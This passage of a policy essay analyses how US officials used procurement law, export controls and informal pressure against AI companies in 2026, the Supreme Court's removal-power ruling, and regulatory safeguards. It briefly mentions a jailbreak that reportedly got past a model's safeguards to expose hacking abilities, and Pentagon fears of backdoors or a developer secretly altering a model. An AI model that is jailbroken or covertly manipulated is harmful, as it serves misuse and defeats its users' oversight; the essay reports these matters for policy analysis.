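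A weaker law can be worth having even when officials are probably hostile. Suppose a duty to report reduces the loss only to 8.5, but lets hostile officials do 2.5 units of harm, just 0.5 more than they could do anyway. Its expected loss is 8.5 + 2.5p, which is lower than the 9.1 + 2p of partial private oversight at every value of p. It is also lower than the stronger regulator's expected loss when p is above about 0.56. On these numbers, distrust of officials is a reason to choose a law that gives them less power to misuse, and private oversight alone is never the best option.

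Any estimate of most of these quantities would be a guess. The easiest to investigate is the harm that officials can do without a new law, because the US government has repeatedly used existing powers against AI companies since 2025.

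## How has the US government used its power over AI companies?

Between February and July 2026, US officials tried to cut one leading AI company off from all federal business, forced two of its models offline and got a second company to restrict a launch. Congress had not passed an AI licensing law, and the officials instead used procurement law, export controls and private pressure. These cases give some idea of what a hostile government could do without a new regulator.

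### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people with no human involved. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the military used Claude. Neither side disputes these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

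In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Dean Ball, the policy writer who attacked NIST's equity guidance, had already left the White House, where he drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that the demand came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael found Anthropic's restrictions too onerous, although earlier Trump appointees at the Pentagon had accepted them.

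Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law. On surveillance, Ball explained to Mounk that the government generally needs a warrant to wiretap someone but can often buy commercial data about the same person and analyse it. Most people were not worth an analyst's time before AI made the analysis almost free. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that a private supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military operations.

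On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

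The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and mocked its links to effective altruism. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Within days the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had begun cutting off Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full sanctions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

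The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations, that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, and that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

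Anthropic answered that a deployed Claude model cannot change by itself, that the company cannot reach it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. By the summer the government had largely abandoned the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a future version.

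### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The suit in California challenged Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252 of the military code, a law from about 2010. The suit in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, challenged a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

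The California judge suspended all the sanctions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. The judge did not accept this, partly because the limits had been in place for two years without complaint and the private negotiations had stayed polite. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract with the words "I think we are very close here." In April the White House was discussing joint work on Claude Mythos with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had called an unacceptable threat.

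The judge also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice or chance to reply. She found that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic either. That section concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, which she read as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none was available without discussing any. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to forbid all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The judge issued a permanent injunction and cancelled the designation (Gellis and Masnick, *supply chain risk*, 2026), but left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers.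 Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the other law, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon buys AI during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act fast. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also quotes Judge Gregory Katsas setting aside "all the crazy rhetoric" and asking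 whether the Pentagon didn't still face an unpredictable model.

Katsas wrote the 2–1 decision of 25 September in the government's favour. "The Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design," he wrote, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On retaliation, the court concluded that the designation came from the company's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

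The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. The ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's boycott are void unless a higher court revives them. The government had already given up much of the boycott. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that Justice Department lawyers had told the California court contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

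The two rulings are harder to reconcile on whether a supplier's open refusal is evidence that it might commit sabotage. The California judge's reasoning is more convincing on the facts, since someone planning to tamper with a product in secret has little reason to start a public argument about it. The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon's judgment of national security risk. Its ruling may matter more to people who fear hostile officials than anything Trump or Hegseth posted, because a future secretary who is more restrained in public could use the same power.

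Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

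Opposition to the sanctions crossed the usual political lines on AI regulation. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians all filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. Ball did too, as did employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, who acted in their personal capacities.

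### A voluntary order on testing

While the lawsuits continued, the White House was arguing over how to handle models as capable as Mythos. In May Trump cancelled an executive order on the subject, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. On 2 June he signed a weaker one. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits much of the change to Sacks, who had left the White House but kept his influence. Sacks kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, and secured a 30-day window for testing before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

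The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability and to decide which results would make it a "covered frontier model". The government also had until 1 August to agree a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer would give the government early access to a covered model so that trusted partners could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out these plans and contrasts them with Biden's "top-down" approach.

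Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause stops officials from citing the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not limit what they can do under other laws, and they used one of those laws ten days later.

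Three days after signing the testing order, the administration extended the Pentagon's position in the contract dispute to the whole government. According to Chatham House, a national security directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the fight with Anthropic. An agency head who had been content with Claude's two restrictions would now need a reason to keep them.

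### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June Anthropic had two new models in use. Mythos 5 was the more sensitive, while Fable 5 was meant for the public and, according to Anthropic, had stronger safeguards. Amazon warned US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that a jailbreak could get past Fable's safeguards and expose its hacking abilities. Bessent already knew about Mythos because big American banks planned to use it. The government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, which relied on unnamed sources for this account.

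The government used export controls, which normally serve to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The directive of 12 June banned anyone who was not a US national from using either model, including foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries. By the next day Anthropic had cut off all users, including Americans, probably because a company that serves the public online does not usually know its users' nationalities and could hardly have checked them all in an afternoon.

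The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive in a letter to the company, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide. The episode lasted 18 days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that the research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic's offer, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the case as a warning against depending on one supplier.

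Both sides have said much less about the danger here than in the Pentagon case, where a court made the government produce its records. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, said only that the administration was balancing innovation with "national security concerns that affect both the United States and our allies." Ball said officials kept changing their explanation until they settled on Anthropic having given access to SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company. He thought it made sense to help a telecoms firm in an allied country with its defences. If SK Telecom was the main worry, the jailbreak cannot fully explain the order. Anthropic maintained that Fable's safeguards were strong enough for public use, and the government accepted public use less than three weeks later.

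The two sides had no agreed scale for judging the flaw. Testers find jailbreaks in most models, but some unlock little while others expose a model's most dangerous abilities to anyone who tries. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared way of rating their severity might have prevented the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). Biden's testing order, since revoked, required developers to report whether users could trick a model past its safeguards.

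### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI was preparing its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic's models were offline. Chatham House noted that in late June OpenAI released them only to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly at the government's request. In July, OpenAI announced a general release after negotiating with several agencies. Officials are not publicly known to have demanded any technical changes, so the known effects on OpenAI were the delay and the narrower first launch.

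OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks "a very productive process" and said there were things to improve next time. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That may be literally true, but OpenAI had just watched a rival lose two models on 90 minutes' notice and would not have treated the request as optional. Altman said on television that a developer wants to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast."

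The government treated OpenAI much more gently than Anthropic, but it dealt with OpenAI before the company had released its models to the public, when there was less to undo. By then OpenAI also knew what might happen if it refused.

### Retaliation, safety or improvisation?

Retaliation is the best explanation of the February sanctions. Officials announced them a day after Amodei's public refusal and justified them by attacking his politics. The sanctions also went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to switch suppliers. They included an order that required even a maker of office software with one defence contract to stop buying Claude, and the government never defended that order on its merits in court. Any administration might have dropped a contractor that put conditions on lawful military use, and the D.C. Circuit majority considered such conditions a sufficient reason for the exclusion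 it reviewed, but those conditions do not explain an order that broad.

The government's later behaviour also fits poorly with a real fear of sabotage. The NSA kept using Anthropic's models even though it is part of the department that had called the company a threat. Ball cited reports that the NSA had even respected Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Retaliation explains the June export controls less well. The complaint came from Amazon and concerned a flaw that would have worried any government concerned about hacking. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, and they also pressured OpenAI, which had agreed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Hostility could still have played a part. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball attributed the controls to a mixture of genuine concern about security,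 officials' unfamiliarity with frontier AI, and politics. That seems about right, although nobody outside the government can say how much each contributed.

Much of the rest looks like improvisation. "Things feel very ad hoc," said Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI. In about a month, Trump cancelled one order for being too strict, signed another that disclaimed licensing, and then approved controls that critics said amounted to licensing. Amazon took a technical warning to the Treasury, although the government's testing center was in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, several times its budget. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that the government had failed from the start to recruit and keep technical experts.

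Improvised decisions can also hide hostility toward a company. If no rule defines how serious a flaw must be to justify government action, an official can give one company 90 minutes and another several weeks without having to explain the difference. A court looking for bias would have no standard for comparing the two decisions. People who think the June controls were an honest mistake therefore have nearly as much reason to want a fixed procedure as people who think they were revenge.

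### Would a law have helped?

Officials did all of this without an AI statute, so blocking new legislation would not have prevented any of it. Opponents of a new regulator can still point to these cases as proof that government will misuse power over AI.

| Action in 2026 | Power used | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide ban and contractor boycott, 27 February | Orders by Trump and Hegseth | The California court suspended both after four weeks |
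| Exclusion from Pentagon systems, 3 March | Supply chain laws of about 2010 and 2018 | The California court rejected the first designation; the D.C. Circuit upheld the second |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export control | The Commerce Department lifted them after 18 days |
| Restricted launch of GPT-5.6, late June | Informal request | OpenAI negotiated a general release |

Anthropic did best where Congress had set specific rules in law. The California judge could check the designation against a definition of supply chain risk and a list of required steps, but there was no comparable text on when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. A lawsuit would not have helped much in June either, since the company's first injunction in March came 17 days after it sued and the export controls lasted 18 days. An informal request is even harder to challenge, particularly when the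 White House denies having made a decision.

Even so, the limits in section 3252 did not restrain Hegseth. He signed the required finding without doing the analysis behind it, and Anthropic waited almost six months for a final judgment. Under the other law, two of three judges deferred to him. An AI statute with careful procedures could fail in the same way, and it would give officials a formal power to block releases, where they now have to improvise one.

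A new law would protect companies better if it closed the older routes and made its own procedure the only way for officials to stop a release. That procedure could require a stated threshold of danger, written evidence, a short period for the company to reply, and a quick appeal, while still allowing a temporary emergency order. If officials kept unrestricted export control powers, they could choose whichever route had fewer safeguards, much as they did ten days after the June order disclaimed licensing. In the formula from the previous section, these cases suggest that e, the harm officials can do without a new law, is larger than many opponents of regulation assume. A law that narrowed existing powers would also reduce H, the loss under a hostile regulator.

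*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 June that Politico had found executives at frontier companies considered Trump's ad hoc approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Many technology billionaires had backed Trump to escape those proposals. Executives have obvious reasons to complain about any government that restricts them, and they may prefer Biden's rules to sudden bans without wanting a strong regulator. But predictability is valuable to a company planning a launch worth billions, and the Treasury's later proposal for an industry-run regulator appealed to the same wish for predictability.

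Earlier in June, before the export controls, Amodei had argued for mandatory testing and audits, and for giving the government power to block or reverse a release when outside assessors found unacceptable risks. With the export controls, the government used a version of that power against his company without the outside assessment. Helen Toner, who leads a security research center at Georgetown and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that a check just before launch would always be under pressure to finish quickly. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch was near.

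Ball worries most about a future in which the government tests models that the public does not know exist, against standards nobody may disclose. The June order's tests are classified, and he expects the NSA to run most of them. "Government monopolization of frontier AI is potentially how we get very scary outcomes," he said, adding that he would make the same criticism under any president. He thinks a society learns to live with a new technology by letting many people use it and react to it, and that a small group of officials with little experience of frontier AI will make brittle decisions for everyone.

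Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, and the company would benefit if the government had less control over its models. But he held this view before he took the job. In his conversation with Mounk, around the time of the Pentagon's designation, he said that powerful AI should stay in private hands under light regulation, and compared government ownership of AI to government ownership of every bank. He has also criticised Anthropic, calling some of Fable's safeguards anti-competitive measures presented as safety.

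The events of 2026 support his warning about access more than his warning about a monopoly. For a few days in late June, the government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 and approved only American ones. But it did not own the models, and the testing scheme was voluntary. State laws on frontier AI remained in force, and developers could still let outside evaluators test any of their models. The classified tests would come closer to a monopoly if companies began treating a pass as permission to launch, because then nobody outside the government could check why a model had failed.

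## Can a government regulator be protected from hostile officials?

For more than a century, Congress tried to protect regulators by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. It started in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. The president chose its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Congress used the same formula in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and later for dozens of other agencies. FTC commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, so a president would fill about three of the five seats in four years if everyone served a full term. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party.

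Protection from removal never made an agency fully independent. The president usually picks the chair, the White House budget office influences policy through funding, and the FTC's priorities changed with each administration. The protection could also keep the wrong person in office. William Humphrey joined the FTC in 1925 mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, and had close ties to lumber companies that the commission had investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt saw him as a hostile official, too conservative for the New Deal, and fired him. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Roosevelt had no right to do so.

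### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over such dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

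Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be free to dismiss them. Roberts found that the FTC exercises executive power by writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court. An agency that enforces Congress's laws against private parties uses executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." Almost any AI regulator would do at least one of these things. Roberts also denied that independence takes politics out of regulation. He thought it often makes an agency more obedient to Congress and leaves voters unsure whom to blame.

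The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it left in place an order that stops Trump from removing the Fed governor Lisa Cook while her case continues (Ballotpedia). The law firm Jones Day (2026) considers the exception narrow because it rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. An AI agency has no comparable history. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority against Slaughter, asked how history could "support both a categorical rule and a carveout" (quoted in Talking Points Memo).

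Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had built much of the government on the 1935 ruling. She also explained why the other traditional protections depend on the rule against dismissal. Without it, a president can defeat a requirement for bipartisan membership by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. Enough firings would reduce a commission to its chair, and the FTC already had only two members left.

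Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this unease. He pointed out that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from a second and prosecution for a new crime announced by a third, all under the same White House. Anthropic had already faced procurement sanctions and export controls within four months, imposed by departments the president controlled before the ruling.

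If Congress wrote dismissal protection into an AI law anyway, a court could strike out the protection and leave the rest of the law standing, as the Supreme Court has usually done with invalid protections. Senators who voted for a power to block models because an independent board would hold it could then see the president gain control of that board. They could guard against this by writing that the blocking power lapses if a court strikes down the protection, although Roberts left arguments about what Congress would have preferred to a later case.

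### Would every AI agency answer to the White House?

Gadinis argues that since *Slaughter* every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. He is right about an office like the one Senator Thune proposed, which could block a model's release. Such an office would enforce a federal law against private companies, which Roberts defined as executive power.

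But Gadinis's "every" is too broad. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and accepted that some bodies created by Congress have no such power. He distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress to legislate, and wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. Congress could therefore probably set up an office that tests frontier models and publishes the results, and prevent the president from dismissing its head. The office could not write binding rules or punish anyone. It would need developers to cooperate, or a congressional committee to subpoena them, and whichever party controlled Congress could put pressure on it.

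Roberts also left open whether the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, may keep their protection. A tribunal that heard appeals against blocked releases might qualify for the same protection, but this is uncertain because, as Sotomayor complained, the majority gave no clear reason for treating specialised courts differently.

Even an official whom the president can fire does not have to do whatever the president wants. The statute still applies, judges can still enforce it, and career staff do most of the work. The Court did not rule on those staff, but Sotomayor feared that its reasoning would extend to them, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already made it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands more policy jobs. It is unclear whether a scientist who designs safety tests would count as making policy.

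### What happened to CAISSI's independence

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at any time. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Anthropic disclosed Mythos and the administration fired the center's new director within days.

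On 8 November, the Associated Press revealed that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a request that fits this plan. In the story, carried by ABC News, critics worried that somebody might alter or mute the center's findings. The White House responded with a general statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

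Both reports concern who supervises the staff, and neither is evidence that anyone changed a finding. Still, the center's managers could lose much of their independence without anyone being fired or any published order that someone could challenge in court. Rules on dismissal would not have prevented this, since Lutnick reportedly invited the White House in. A law requiring the center to publish each evaluation by a fixed date would have given Congress a firmer requirement to enforce when publication stopped.

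### Safeguards that survive the ruling

One way Congress can still limit officials, whoever holds the job, is to write their powers narrowly. Gorsuch gave examples of broad powers, such as the FTC's power to ban "unfair or deceptive" practices and the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) power to license broadcasters according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity." In 2025 the FCC's chairman, annoyed by a television host's remarks, hinted at "additional work" for the agency unless broadcasters took action. An AI law that let officials block any "unsafe" model would invite similar threats. If the law instead let them block a model only for, for example, giving serious help with building biological weapons, they would struggle to defend a condition about equity or "woke" answers. They could still exaggerate a danger that the law covers.

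Narrow laws can also become outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that this may soon happen to rules triggered by a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it. An agency could update the trigger, but doing so is difficult and gives officials back some of the discretion that the narrow wording removed. Carnegie suggested regulating the large companies themselves, as governments do in finance and insurance. This trigger would last longer, but it would also give an official who wanted to pressure the industry a short list of companies already under the regulator's authority.

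A duty to publish reasons makes unequal treatment, like that of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, easier to see. With published reasons, outside researchers could also have compared the danger claimed in Anthropic's case with that of other jailbreaks. The duty does little when the evidence is classified, and officials can write reasons to fit a decision they have already made, as Hegseth did when he signed the finding against Anthropic.

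Courts can overturn a decision that breaks the statute, but the company usually has to bear the loss while it sues. Congress could instead require the agency to persuade a judge before it blocks a release, except in a short emergency. Gorsuch wants independent judges and juries to decide disputes over private rights, so this requirement might appeal to some of the justices who ended dismissal protection. It would slow a well-meaning regulator as well as a hostile one. Judges may also defer to the government on security, as the D.C. Circuit did, and they cannot help a company that gives in to an informal request.

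An expiry date deals with what Gorsuch called a "ratchet effect." Congress can grant a power by a simple majority, but a president who likes having it will veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If the power expires after three years, a hostile president needs the consent of both chambers to keep it. An expiry date is probably the strongest safeguard against a president who abuses a law. But it is dangerous if the hostile officials want no oversight, because either chamber could end a sound regulator by doing nothing. Each renewal would also give legislators a chance to demand something unrelated in return for their votes.

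Legislators can also require developers to disclose information without requiring approval to release a model. A developer publishes its safety plan and test results, then releases the model when it chooses, so officials have no approval to withhold. Officials could still investigate some companies' disclosures more aggressively than others, or ignore false disclosures from companies they like. A disclosure law alone also gives nobody the power to stop a developer that truthfully reports a serious danger and releases the model anyway.

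### Amodei's case for stronger powers

Dario Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June that government be able to block dangerous releases, but it also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power." The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the plan to aviation safety testing and contrasted it with OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's plan included civil penalties for false statements and at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from picking the most lenient one.

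In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would cover earlier stages of development. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the waiting period a "speed limit" and noted that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, reported that the proposals were received coolly outside the company.

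Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic already has evaluation teams and its own waiting period, while a newer company would have to set up both. But the waiting period would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so the plan does not simply protect the leader.

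Even if Amodei's motives are entirely good, the president could abuse the blocking power. After *Slaughter*, he could fire whoever held it and try to use it against Anthropic, as officials used export controls in June. A power over training is easier to abuse than a power over releases, because outsiders may not know that the model exists and cannot test whether the stated danger is real. Evaluators inside the company could help if the law let them publish their disagreement with the government. A stricter limit would let officials act only after an independent evaluator had found a listed danger, much as Amodei proposed in June for blocked releases. A hostile official would then need an evaluator's help to block a harmless model, though he could still ignore a finding that a model was dangerous.

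Parekh pointed out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Trump will still have the veto, and his appointees would run any agency Congress created until January 2029. A Congress that distrusts him would have to decide whether the risk from frontier models justifies giving his administration more power over the companies that build them.

### Overseers outside Washington

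California's governor does not answer to the president, and the state has had a frontier AI law in force since January 2026. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No California official has to approve a model's release. To keep the law's coverage current, a state department will recommend updates to its definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

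On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the worst laws and threaten to withhold some broadband money from states. He also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what models output. Slaughter's case was still before the Supreme Court then. Since the ruling, the president can fire a commissioner who refuses such a request.

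A president cannot repeal a state law by order, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. SB 53 still applied when Gadinis described its duties in September 2026, nine months after the order. But the order made it riskier for other states to legislate.

Two foreign overseers are further from the president's control. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. From August 2026, under the act's timetable, the Commission can demand documents, test models, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and remove a model from the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such powers and relies on developers for access, but it has more money than CAISI and published its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 while CAISI was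 withholding reports.

Neither the EU's AI Office nor Britain's AI Security Institute is free of politics. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also pursues trade and industrial policy. The British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and dropped bias and free speech from its work, months before Lutnick made a similar change to the American institute. British and European evaluators also need access to American models, which another order like the June export controls could cut off just when an independent opinion on the danger would be most useful.

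### Do more regulators make things safer?

The answer depends on what each regulator can do. If there are three regulators, each with an independent 30% chance of being hostile, the chance of trouble varies greatly with how their powers are arranged.

| Arrangement | What goes wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator can block a release | It misuses the power | 30% |
| Any of three can block alone | At least one misuses the power | 66% |
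| Two of three must agree to block | At least two misuse the power | 22% |
| Three test and publish separately | All three suppress a finding | 3% |

People who fear that officials will hold up harmless models should therefore dislike a system with several separate permissions. People who fear lax officials could like the same system, because a dangerous model would need all three permissions, and the chance that all three officials are hostile is only 3%. Separate testing and publication should worry both groups least, since one honest tester can expose a problem and no tester can block a product.

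The 3% estimate is too low if one government can influence all the testers. If Washington had a one-in-ten chance of cutting off or silencing all three at once, the chance of losing every honest report would rise to about 12%. The figures also don't reflect that some blocks would do more harm than others. A company can survive a hostile decision in Brussels by leaving the European market, though that would be expensive, but it cannot easily move its staff and data centres out of the United States.

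Congress could reduce the number of overseers to one by overriding the state laws. In its June framework, Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strict. That condition covers only what the rules say, so it would not help if a president told the federal agency to stop enforcing them. Congress has dealt with this problem before in the federal law on children's online privacy, which lets state attorneys general bring their own cases. An AI law could give them the same right.

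## How would private regulators licensed by the government work?

Some people distrust officials but also doubt that AI companies will police themselves. One compromise is for the government to license private regulators, which then compete for the companies' business. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this for AI in December 2019. By autumn 2026, California and Connecticut had enacted parts of the idea, and a bipartisan bill in Congress would make the scheme compulsory for the largest developers.

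### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020) noted in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. The people who design regulation work on public budgets, and few have technical training. Clark and Hadfield expected agencies to keep falling behind unless someone could profit from inventing better ways to regulate.

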